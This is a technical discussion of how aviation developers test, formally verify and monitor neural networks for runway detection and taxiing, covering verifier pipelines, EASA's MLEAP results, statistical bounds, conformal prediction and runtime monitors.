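A developer can combine testing a network with proving things about it. Methods that need little compute can settle most of the images, leaving only the hard ones to a verifier that needs much more.

### From the cheapest method to the most expensive

The usual sequence for local robustness has four steps:

1. Run the network on the test set. This gives the average error rate, and the images that the network labels wrongly need no further work.
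2. Attack the remaining images. An adversarial search uses the network's own arithmetic to work out which small pixel changes raise a wrong score fastest, and then tries them. If the label flips, the image has a counterexample.
3. Run an incomplete verifier such as CROWN on the images that survive. It computes bounds in a single pass and proves the easy cases.
4. Give the rest to a complete verifier such as Marabou, with a time limit.

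An attack that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove that none exist, as MathWorks warns users of its attack function. An incomplete verifier, by contrast, can confirm that an image is robust but can't show that it isn't.

Here is an example with 1,000 images. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Images at the start | Counterexamples | Proofs | Images left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
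| Test set | 1,000 | 100 wrong labels | – | 900 | Seconds |
| Adversarial search, 1 second each | 900 | 300 | – | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Incomplete verifier, 2 seconds each | 600 | – | 420 | 180 | 20 minutes |
| Complete verifier, 1 hour at most | 180 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 80 hours |

The network is provably robust on 510 images, and 60 remain undecided, so between 51% and 57% of the 1,000 images are both correctly labelled and robust. Suppose the complete verifier would have needed one minute for each of the 300 images that the search settled and five for each of the 420 easy proofs, roughly as in the Airbus taxiing study. The two fast steps then take 35 minutes instead of 40 hours. Most of the remaining 80 hours of computing goes to the 60 undecided images.

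The best order depends on the network. A developer should start with the method that takes the least time per image it settles. In the example, the search takes one second per image and settles a third of them, which works out to 3 seconds per settled image. The incomplete verifier takes two seconds per image and would settle 420 of the 900, or about 4.3 seconds per settled image. If the network were so robust that the search succeeded on only one image in 20, the search would take 20 seconds per settled image, and the verifier should go first.

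Changing the order affects the computing time but not the conclusions, because no image can have both a counterexample and a valid proof. Running the attack on some of the proven images is therefore worthwhile, since a single success would reveal a bug in the verifier.

### What Airbus' open tools automate

Airbus has published software for much of this sequence. According to the documentation, Airbus' *Decomon*, its open-source library decomon computes upper and lower bounds on a network's output when the input varies, for networks built in Keras, a popular programming library. Slides from ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, list CROWN and its faster hybrid with interval bounds among decomon's methods, so decomon is an incomplete verifier.

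A companion library, *AIROBAS*, connects the steps. Users load a network and images, define the property to check and choose the methods. The standard methods include adversarial attacks from the public CleverHans collection and proofs with decomon. Users can add other verifiers, and the ANITI slides show a tool called Keras2Marabou, which presumably converts networks for use with Marabou.

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024), the industrial example that accompanies Airobas, studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations, not networks that process images. According to slides by Boumazouza (2025), the network has 216 inputs, which describe loads on the aircraft, and predicts stress at 81 points. Even the small taxiing classifier has almost five times as many inputs. Users of the software must also choose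 the perturbation set and the images that represent the ODD themselves, and a mistake in either would make every proof in the pipeline less relevant.

### What MLEAP tried

EASA's MLEAP project tested such methods against the learning assurance objectives. Its partners were Airbus Protect (Airbus' risk-management subsidiary), LNE (the French national testing laboratory) and Numalis (which sells a verifier called Saimple). The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives the partners' opinion and does not bind the agency. When EASA (2024) announced the report, it wrote that the findings would support its rulemaking and its work on the joint industry standard.

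The project had three aviation use cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, and finding damage in photographs of aircraft. The partners also practised on public examples, including a network that detects craters in images from a space lander.

They used three formal tools, Saimple, ERAN and Nnenum. Saimple and ERAN rely on abstract interpretation, which encloses all the altered images in a simple geometric shape and calculates a shape that contains every possible output. The simplest version, interval bounds, uses a box. More complicated shapes give tighter results but take longer to compute.

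For the crater classifier, the partners ran ERAN on 1,312 images. When every pixel could change by one grey level, it proved 1,129 images stable using zonotopes and 1,212 using polytopes, a more precise type of shape. At two grey levels, the numbers fell to 72 and 157. The partners suggest that the network may have counterexamples or that the bounds may be too loose. An adversarial search on the 1,155 images left unproven by polytopes could have helped distinguish these explanations in minutes.

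Proofs went further for physical defects, such as the bright streak that radiation can leave across a space camera's image. Even when the pixels in a streak could take any value from black to white, the tool proved 618 of 1,228 images stable, about half. The proof is easier because a streak changes few pixels, even though each can change completely. Each streak position needs its own proof. The tool proved 68% of images stable in one class and 25% in the other, and the partners took this as a sign that training had not prepared the network equally well for both.

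### Inspecting aircraft for damage

The visual inspection system is the aviation use case most similar to a runway detector. It uses YOLOv5, an object detector with over 21 million parameters, to draw boxes around dents and other damage. The original network used the SiLU activation function, a smooth curve that takes a lot of computation to bound. To make verification practical, the partners trained a version with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines.

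The new version performed very differently from the original. Its average precision was 80% on one class of dent, compared with 52% for the original, but only 15% on another, compared with 67%. The partners ran their proofs on the LeakyReLU version and their tests with blur, noise and brightness changes on the original. An applicant couldn't combine those results in a certification file, because neither network has both kinds of evidence.

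For the proofs, the partners took 48 random images containing 105 labelled objects, of which the network classified 61 correctly. They let pixels on and around each detected box change by about one level. EASA's report states that every box stayed stable, including the wrong ones. For larger changes, Saimple's bounds were too loose to give a meaningful result. Each analysis took about half an hour.

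The tests on the original network used 522 images and changed them by well over one level. Blur in one direction, as from a moving camera, badly reduced precision for both classes of dent. With ordinary blur, precision for one class dropped sharply and then levelled off at around 30%. The proofs covered only tiny changes, so they could not have revealed these serious weaknesses.

### What the partners recommend

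For LM-11, the stability of the training algorithm, they recommend retraining the network on different parts of the data and comparing the results statistically. They did this for the crater classifier, whose accuracy fell by up to 20% after they removed some training images and then recovered when they removed more. The first images removed were mostly of craters seen from directly above, which unbalanced the training set, and the next were mostly of craters seen at an angle, which balanced it again. Removing just one image per class sometimes caused a large drop too, though different random starting weights could also explain such a drop.

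Retraining often takes too long. Basic training of the inspection network took four days, so the partners repeated only the final stage, which takes minutes. They estimated that one training run of a large speech network would take 2,000 days on their server without graphics processors.

EASA's *MLEAP* recommends formal methods for LM-12, the stability of the trained model in normal conditions. For LM-13, robustness in adverse conditions, it recommends statistical tests at the edges of the ODD and scenarios designed by experts. It suggests that field trials and similar methods, which give less confidence than statistics or proofs, may suit functions of low criticality.

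The advice for LM-12 fits the collision-avoidance networks best. These have only five inputs, so Nnenum could check whole regions of the ODD instead of the area around single examples. It proved seven of ten safety properties and found counterexamples to the other three. The measured results support formal methods for images only when few pixels change or when all of them change very little. The partners conclude that only an industrial product such as Saimple could serve as a single tool for every use case. Numalis sells Saimple, so another laboratory should repeat the comparison.

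In a medical example, several heart recordings on which the network was unusually unstable turned out to be mislabelled. A developer can therefore also use a verifier to choose which labels a person should check first.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that $n$ trials pass without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is only 5%:

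$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour in this way, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 820 years to accumulate them. For a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵, the same fleet would need 300,000 hours, or 30 days. This difference is one practical reason to keep learned components out of functions whose failure would be catastrophic. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and if the developers then retrain the network, the count of hours starts again.

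The Airbus taxiing classifier labelled 1,145 of 1,342 images correctly, so its measured error rate was 14.7%, with a 95% upper bound of about 16.4%. Even if all 1,342 labels had been correct, the upper bound would have been 0.22%, or one error in 450 images. A test set of this size can show that a classifier is poor, but it is far too small to show that one is good enough for a critical function.

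These figures treat the images as independent, but the images came from video. If they amounted to only 100 independent views, the same error rate would have an upper bound of about 22%.

Flight tests have this problem too. Daedalean studied camera-based landing guidance with the FAA, which published the results as *Neural network based runway landing guidance for general aviation autoland* (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021). Flight data is valuable for such a system because the camera, vibration and light are real, but the number of approaches matters more than the number of images. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 approaches with 1,200 images each and no errors, counting all 120,000 images as independent gives an upper bound of one error in 40,000 images. Counting approaches gives a bound of 3%, which is the safer figure for the chance that the next approach goes wrong. If all 100 approaches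 were to the same three runways, even 3% would be too optimistic for a new airport.

### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

RoMA, the method Levy and Perl recommend, is designed to avoid the $3/n$ limit. It randomly alters one image repeatedly and records the highest score any wrong class receives each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescales them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong class's score would exceed a chosen threshold.

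Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the probability of exceeding it is about 10⁻⁹. A thousand samples are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation, so RoMA can calculate this probability within seconds. Without the bell-curve assumption, 1,000 samples with no failure only bound the probability at 0.3%.

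Nearly all of the assurance therefore comes from the curve. The samples can't check the part of the curve that determines the reported failure rate, because the highest of 1,000 scores usually lies only just over three standard deviations above the average. If an unusual combination of pixels flips the label in one alteration out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 samples will contain it. The true failure rate would then be 100,000 times the reported one.

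Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve. They also cite a comparison with exact calculations on the small collision-avoidance networks, where RoMA's probabilities differed from the true ones by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes to compute instead of hours. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate for ordinary probabilities, but to support a claim of 10⁻⁹, the comparison would have to include failures that rare.

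A related tool, gRoMA, averages the scores of many images of one class and calculates a margin of error without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. For 1,000 independent images, the standard formula behind it gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin accounts for the choice of images but not for errors in each image's score, which still comes from RoMA.

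### Conformal prediction for runway boxes

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for future predictions. For a runway detector, it works like this:

1. The developer sets aside $n$ calibration images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, the program measures how far each edge of the predicted box would have to move outwards to reach the true edge.
3. It sorts these distances separately for the left, right, top and bottom edges. If the developer accepts a share $\alpha$ of boxes that cut off part of the runway, each edge may use up a quarter of $\alpha$.
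4. For each edge, it takes the distance at position $(1-\alpha/4)(n+1)$ in the sorted list, rounded up, and widens every future box by that amount.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and 999 calibration images, the margin for each edge is the 925th smallest distance. The widened box then contains the whole runway with at least 70% probability. The guarantee holds for any detector and any pattern of errors, because it depends only on where a new error would fall among the sorted calibration distances.

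*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applied the method to two YOLO detectors on LARD images, with a target of 70%. The margins were either a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box's size:

| Detector | Margin | Average margin per side | Boxes that cover the whole runway | Ordinary average precision | Average precision if full coverage is required |
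|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | 0 | – | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 8.8 pixels | 77.1% | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Percentage | 12.2 pixels | 75.9% | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | None | 0 | – | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 7.0 pixels | 75.7% | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | Percentage | 9.9 pixels | 73.9% | 96.7% | 52.7% |

Coverage exceeded the target in every case, probably because splitting $\alpha$ equally among the edges is cautious. Errors on different edges often occur together, so fewer boxes fail than the sum of the edge error rates suggests. The ordinary detectors scored almost perfectly by the usual measure but hardly ever drew a box around the entire runway. This is the most useful finding for a designer whose next network needs all four corners.

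About a quarter of the widened boxes still cut off part of the runway. A developer can set a higher target for the share of boxes that contain the whole runway, but the number of calibration images limits how high it can be. A target of 99.9% needs at least 3,999 calibration images, more than the 2,315 in the study's whole test set. Near the limit, the largest error for each edge determines the margin, and the boxes may become too large to be useful.

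The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning the calibration images and the new image could swap places without changing the probabilities. Images drawn at random from one collection satisfy this condition, but it fails at a new airport, with a dirty lens, or for a series of frames from one approach. The 70% is also an average over all images, so coverage could be 95% near the runway and 45% far away.

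Fixed margins are also too large for distant runways. In the earlier camera example, a runway 6,000 metres away would be about four pixels wide if the image were reduced to the 640 pixels that these detectors use. The YOLOv5 margins of 11.8 pixels on the left and 8.9 on the right would make the box about six times as wide as the runway. Percentage margins avoid this, but they add more than necessary when the runway is close. A developer could calibrate separately for each distance segment, but each segment would then have fewer images.

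### Vetting one answer at a time

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for judging whether to trust a single answer. (The TaxiNet proof is unrelated and by a different Katz.) For each new image, the method makes 1,000 randomly altered copies and counts how many receive the same label as the original. If the count is above a threshold, it accepts the label. Otherwise it passes the image to a person. The idea is that a correctly labelled image usually lies in a large region with the same label, whereas an adversarial input lies in a small pocket surrounded by other labels.

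The program calibrates the threshold and the size of the alterations using normal and attacked images. It tries many combinations and gives more weight to catching attacks than to accepting normal images. It does this separately for each class because some classes are much more stable than others.

The tests of DEM used two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. With the ResNet network, DEM detected between 88% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the class, compared with 43% to 57% for an established method called LID. But it also rejected many good answers. It accepted 99% of the normal frog images, 63% of the aeroplanes and only 51% of the cats. The check took less than 0.003 seconds per image on a laptop.

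A version with two thresholds adds an "unknown" category between acceptance and rejection, so a person has to check only the doubtful cases. However, a pilot on approach may not have time to examine a doubtful image.

According to the study's introduction, the best classes are good enough for aerospace requirements, but according to its evaluation, the results as a whole don't meet the standards. The second claim is easier to defend, because the frog class had 452 attacked images for ResNet, so even a perfect score would have left an upper bound of 0.7% on the share of missed attacks, and the actual score was 99%.

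The test also differs from how aviation would use DEM. Katz and colleagues removed every image that the networks mislabelled without an attack, so their figures measure only how well DEM detects deliberate attacks. Most errors in flight would occur without an attack, like the taxiing classifier's 197 wrong labels. If a network mistakes a distant truck for empty tarmac, it may well give the same answer for all 1,000 copies of the image, and DEM would then accept the wrong label.

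### Samples or proofs

Advocates of statistical certification argue that proofs don't scale to large networks. Levy and Perl add that verifiers need access to a network's weights, which many commercial developers keep secret. That objection is weaker in aviation, because a manufacturer can make access a condition of buying the network. Scale is the more serious problem. Verifiers have handled networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for tiny changes to the input or for changes described by a single number, such as brightness.

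Advocates of proof reply that samples miss rare cases and worst cases. In slides on Airbus's work, Ducoffe (2022) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none.

Worst-case and statistical assessments of the same network can differ and both be correct. In the earlier example, the worst shifts of 0.05 per pixel raise the unit's sum by 5.12, while random shifts of the same size typically change it by only 0.16. Suppose the label flips if the sum rises by 1.6. An attack would find a counterexample immediately, but the probability that random shifts reach 1.6 is below 10⁻²¹, so no practical amount of random testing would find one. The failure hardly matters if the only threat is independent noise from the camera's sensor, but it could matter for image compression or a shadow, which change neighbouring pixels together.

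The methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | How often is the network wrong on scenes like these? | The images are independent and resemble those in service |
| Random alterations | How likely is a random change to flip this label? | Real changes resemble the random ones |
| Adversarial search | Can this attack find a failure near this image? | None if it succeeds; if it fails, the question stays open |
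| Proof | Does any change in the perturbation set flip this label? | The set contains the changes that occur |
| Conformal prediction | How large a margin covers the chosen share of cases? | New images are exchangeable with the calibration images |

A developer can combine proof and statistics in one statement, using proof to cover changes to each image and statistics to cover the choice of images. In the taxiing study, 1,103 of the 1,342 test images were correctly labelled and proved robust to contrast changes of up to 0.1. If the images are independent and representative, the developer can state with 95% confidence that at least 80% of the scenes in service have both properties. Images that the verifier leaves undecided count as failures, so the statement remains valid even when the verifier runs out of time.

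By the same calculation, even if all 1,342 images had passed, up to one scene in 450 could still lack these properties, because a proof about one scene gives no information about a scene that nobody photographed. To lower that figure, the developer has to collect more independent scenes.

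## Monitoring the network in flight

In service, an aircraft's camera will record scenes that no test or proof covered. A manufacturer can therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks the network's inputs or outputs in flight and rejects any that appear unreliable. Tests and proofs from development still matter because a monitor that misses one error in ten is a great help only if the network is rarely wrong. If the network is often wrong, many errors will still get through.

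### Network, monitor, decision rule and fallback

The network produces an output, such as an estimate of the aircraft's offset from the centreline, and the monitor checks for signs that the output is wrong. A decision rule sets how many signs are needed before the system ignores the network and switches to a fallback.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation by Cofer of the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, lists four places where a monitor can look:

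| What the monitor examines | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|
| The network's input | The image is darker than almost all the training images |
| The network's internal values | The values differ from those that accompanied correct answers |
| The network's output | The four runway corners don't fit a runway of the known size |
| The aircraft | It is about to leave the runway |

The fallback can be a pilot, a conventional sensor or a stop. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system in which the camera supplements GPS and the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams. If the monitor rejects the camera's output, the aircraft can still use the other two. An aircraft on the ground can also brake, but one on approach has to climb away and try again. A pilot can take over in either case but needs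 time to react. At a typical approach speed of 70 metres per second, the aircraft travels 350 metres in five seconds.

The alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with its nose 10° off the runway's direction, so it drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If the system takes two seconds to react and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second each second, it moves about 3.9 metres sideways before it stops. If the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline, the warning sign must appear while the aircraft is within about 6 metres of the centreline.

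### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is a correct answer that the monitor rejects. A missed detection is a wrong answer that it accepts. Dario and colleagues measured both for a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic test images, using three monitors:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the approach cone. It assumes that GPS and inertial sensors supply these values.
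- The out-of-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The "out-of-model-scope" monitor examines values from the detector's last layer before the output. During development, a program groups the values from correct detections and draws a box around each group. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside all the boxes.

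The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a fairly strict standard that required an IoU of at least 0.7. These percentages follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
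| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reduced the share of images with an accepted wrong answer from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the share to 12.0%. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was much more likely to reject a wrong answer than a correct one.

The scoring in the table is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor. The monitor is designed to reject detections made when the aircraft is outside the approach cone, but the scoring counts these rejections as false alarms if the detector found the runway. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in a safety-critical system.

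A monitor that checks 30 images a second makes 3,600 checks in a two-minute approach, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces an average of 3.6 false alarms per approach. The decision rule could require ten alarms among 15 successive images, which would remove isolated false alarms but delay a real alarm by up to half a second. It would not remove ten false alarms in a row caused by one misleading view.

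### When the two error rates multiply

Suppose a network is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and its monitor misses one error in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect one undetected error in 100,000 approaches. But this is correct only if the monitor is no worse at detecting errors in the conditions where the network makes most of them. Here is an invented example in which it is worse:

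| Conditions | Share of approaches | Network is wrong | Monitor misses the error | Undetected errors per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 99% | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| Low sun shining into the lens | 1% | 9% | 60% | 540 |

The network is still wrong on about one approach in 1,000 overall. A developer who measured the miss rate only in ordinary light would predict 10 undetected errors per million approaches, but there are 541.

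Averaging the miss rate over all approaches doesn't solve the problem. If $e$ is the network's error rate in given conditions and $m$ the share of those errors that the monitor misses, the overall rate of undetected errors is

$$E[e\,m] = E[e]\,E[m] + \text{Cov}(e, m),$$

where $E$ is the average over all approaches. The covariance, $\text{Cov}(e,m)$, is positive if $m$ tends to be high where $e$ is high. In the example, the product of the averages is only 16 per million, and the covariance accounts for the other 525.

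In Dario and colleagues' tests, the out-of-model-scope monitor missed 80% of the detector's errors on unaltered images. Adding strong noise raised the detector's error rate from 20% to 82% and the monitor's miss rate to 94%. The monitor takes its values from the detector, so noise that disturbs one can easily disturb the other.

The out-of-distribution monitor works directly on the image. It rejected every image with strong noise, but it also rejected 95% of the images with the strongest fog filter, even though the detector was still right on 71% of them. With medium "frosted" blur, it rejected only 16% of the detector's errors.

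Using several monitors helps if they miss different errors. On the unaltered images, the three monitors together missed 52% of the errors. Independent monitors with the same individual miss rates would have missed 49%, so these three were close to independent of one another. However, the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly not independent of the detector.

Systems that share a sensor can also fail at the same time. Pilots would need a camera-based landing aid most when GPS is jammed, but the jamming would disable an ODD monitor that takes its position from GPS.

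The most direct way to test a monitor is to measure how often it misses the network's own errors, but a good network makes few of them. If the network is wrong on one image in 1,000, a test with 10,000 images yields about ten errors. Even if the monitor catches all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 26%. Developers therefore often test monitors on artificial faults, which are plentiful but may be easier to detect than real ones.

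### A landing network that estimates its own error

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that estimates how accurate each of its answers is. Stanford University and Acubed carried out the work, which Acubed funded.

The network receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and locates the runway's four corners. For each corner, it calculates a coarse grid of scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the grid positions. If one cell has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.25, the estimate lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so it can be finer than the grid spacing. But if two distant positions have equal weights, the estimate is the point halfway between them, where there may be no corner.

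The network also outputs a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each corner's horizontal and vertical position. To train it, a program can minimise

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \ln\sigma$$

for each coordinate, where $y$ is the true position and $\mu$ the predicted one. If the error is 2 pixels, this comes to 2.0 for $\sigma = 1$, 1.19 for $\sigma = 2$ and 1.51 for $\sigma = 4$. The network therefore does best when $\sigma$ matches the size of its typical error on similar images. Conformal prediction, by comparison, calculates its margins once from past errors.

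The average error was 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels with three standard network designs, and 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels when the same designs had a conventional output layer. The team measured these errors on 1,261 LARD images that it chose at random and kept out of training. The training set therefore probably included other images of the same runways, so the errors at an unfamiliar airport may well be larger.

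#### Calibration

A network's uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is wrong. For example, 90% of the true positions should lie within the ranges to which the network assigns a 90% probability. To test this, Valentin and colleagues compared the assigned probability with the actual share of true positions in the range, at many levels of probability. The network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing every $\sigma$ by about 20%. Without this correction, a range that should contain 95% of the true positions would contain only about 90%.

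The training formula may be part of the cause. As published, it gives the logarithm twice the weight it has above, which would make the network's $\sigma$ about 30% too small. This may only be a misprint, which is easy to check in the code.

Calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful. A forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated over a year. Valentin and colleagues therefore also checked that the typical $\sigma$ was small, at about one pixel. Calibration is also an average, like the coverage of conformal prediction, so the estimates can be calibrated overall but overconfident far from the runway.

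#### Checking that the corners fit together

The network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, so the team added a check that doesn't rely on $\sigma$ alone. They adapted it from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. A receiver with more signals than it needs to calculate its position can check whether they all agree. For a runway, the check works like this:

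1. A program finds the camera pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to those with a large $\sigma$.
2. It calculates where the runway's real corners would appear from that pose.
3. It divides each difference between the calculated and predicted positions by $\sigma$, squares the results and adds them up.
4. If the sum is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the whole answer.

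Four corners have eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the sum exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 answers. If every $\sigma$ is too small by a factor of 1.2, the sum grows by a factor of 1.44, and the same threshold gives about eight false alarms in 1,000.

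If every $\sigma$ is too large, the check raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues' own reasoning implies that underconfidence is the less safe mistake for this monitor, although they describe it as the safer one. The final comparison in the printed algorithm is also reversed, so it would reject the answers that fit best.

The team had seen the network place the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. To test the check, they simulated this error in every validation image. The resulting sums were clearly separate from those for the normal outputs, but the team reported no detection rate and tested no smaller errors.

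The check can't detect errors that are consistent with a different pose. If all four corners shift together, for instance, they may match the view from a slightly different position or angle. Valentin and colleagues warn that the check gets worse as the corners' errors become more correlated, and blur or distortion in the image could easily affect all four corners in the same way. More key points would help. Boeing's 16 points have 32 coordinates, which would leave 26 for the check instead of two.

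The health monitor in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* checks the network's confidence and the geometry of the runway corners. A parallel runway of the same size would pass the geometry check, because its corners fit together just as well, so the monitor separately checks whether the camera sees the expected runway.

The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. That is fast enough for an approach, but the images were already cropped around the runway, and a flight computer may be slower. The team didn't test the system in flight and calls for further studies with real images.

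### Evidence from inside the network

A network might find runways by relying on something irrelevant, such as the colours of one image generator, and neither a good test score nor consistent corners would reveal it. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, looked for such problems in the network's internal values.

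They trained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches, to locate runway corners in LARD 2.0 images. Each image has 256 patches, and the network describes each patch with a list of 384 numbers, $z$. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so a program looked for 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, such that a few of them add up to approximately the right list:

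$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}.$$

Here $d_j$ is an atom and $x_j$ is how strongly it is present. At most eight of the $x_j$ may be nonzero for each patch, but the atoms still reproduced over 90% of the variation in the lists.

#### Content and style

The images came from four generators, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. An atom that is equally common in all four probably represents content, such as a runway edge, while one that appears mostly in images from one generator probably represents style. The researchers measured this difference with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an atom's four frequencies divided by their average. If an atom appears in 2.0%, 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.0% of the patches, the coefficient is 0.04. If the frequencies are 4%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.1%, it is 1.6.

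They labelled the atoms with coefficients below the median "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". In a sample of both kinds, the contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, and the stylistic ones to textures and rendering flaws. But because the split is at the median, half of the atoms count as contentful however badly a network has learned its task.

The study then estimated how much the network's final layer relies on each atom. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total, which the abstract describes as "almost all". A second network, trained from scratch, reached 80%, although its average error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. The measure therefore didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one. It may also favour contentful atoms by design, because it gives more weight to common atoms, and rare atoms tend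 to have more uneven frequencies.

#### A monitor based on the atoms

Valentin and colleagues then built an out-of-model-scope monitor that checks whether the atoms the network needs are present. The monitor rejects an image by default. Each selected atom present in the image raises its score, and the monitor accepts the image if the score is high enough. A training program selected 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were contentful.

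The test measured how well the monitor's score separated crops that contained the whole runway from crops that contained none of its four corners. The AUROC was 0.96, meaning that a random crop of the first kind had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random crop of the second kind.

AUROC measures how well the scores separate good crops from bad ones, not the share of bad crops the monitor detects. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can be set to wrongly reject 11% of the good crops and wrongly accept 11% of the bad ones. To reduce false alarms to 1%, it would have to accept 44% of the bad crops. The task is also easier than monitoring an approach, where the runway is usually in view and the monitor must judge whether the network has located its corners accurately. The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels, which can matter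 a great deal when the runway is far away.

#### What EASA asks for

The researchers read EASA's concept paper as requiring a system to monitor its "situation representation" as well as its input and output, and they take that representation to include a network's internal values. However, the objectives they cite, such as HF-01, come from its guidance on human factors, which is mainly about how people and AI systems work together. It is unclear whether EASA would accept a list of active atoms as evidence for these objectives.

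Such a list gives an inspector something to examine beyond test scores. To use it for certification, a developer would have to specify in advance which atoms the task requires and show that retraining produces similar ones. Removing individual atoms and measuring the effect would show whether the network depends on them. The paper leaves all of this to future work. It also notes that an atom representing clear sky would count as content if all four generators show clear skies.

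### Run-time assurance for taxiing

Collins built a monitored taxiing system in a DARPA research programme, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A network estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline, and three conventional monitors make their own estimates:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from its measured velocity. It is the preferred source, but small errors accumulate. A sideways velocity error of 0.05 metres per second becomes 3 metres after a minute.
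- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS monitor's estimate.
- The inertial monitor calculates the offset from measured acceleration. It takes over when neither of the others is available.

A selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A "contingency manager" then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover and avoids some unnecessary stops, which would leave the aircraft stationary on the runway as a hazard to others. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, so that the system can return to normal after a temporary problem.

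Collins tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to taxi at 4 pm, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi at noon. According to Cofer, the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation doesn't give the number of runs or how often the system stopped unnecessarily.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested a learned monitor in the X-Plane simulator. The monitor, an autoencoder, compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on images from clear mornings, so a poor reconstruction suggests unfamiliar conditions. Darkness or bad weather set in after 13 to 19 seconds, and the fallback was to brake to a stop within 6 metres of the centreline. More than 80% of the runs in which the system intervened would otherwise have ended in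 failure, so up to a fifth of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

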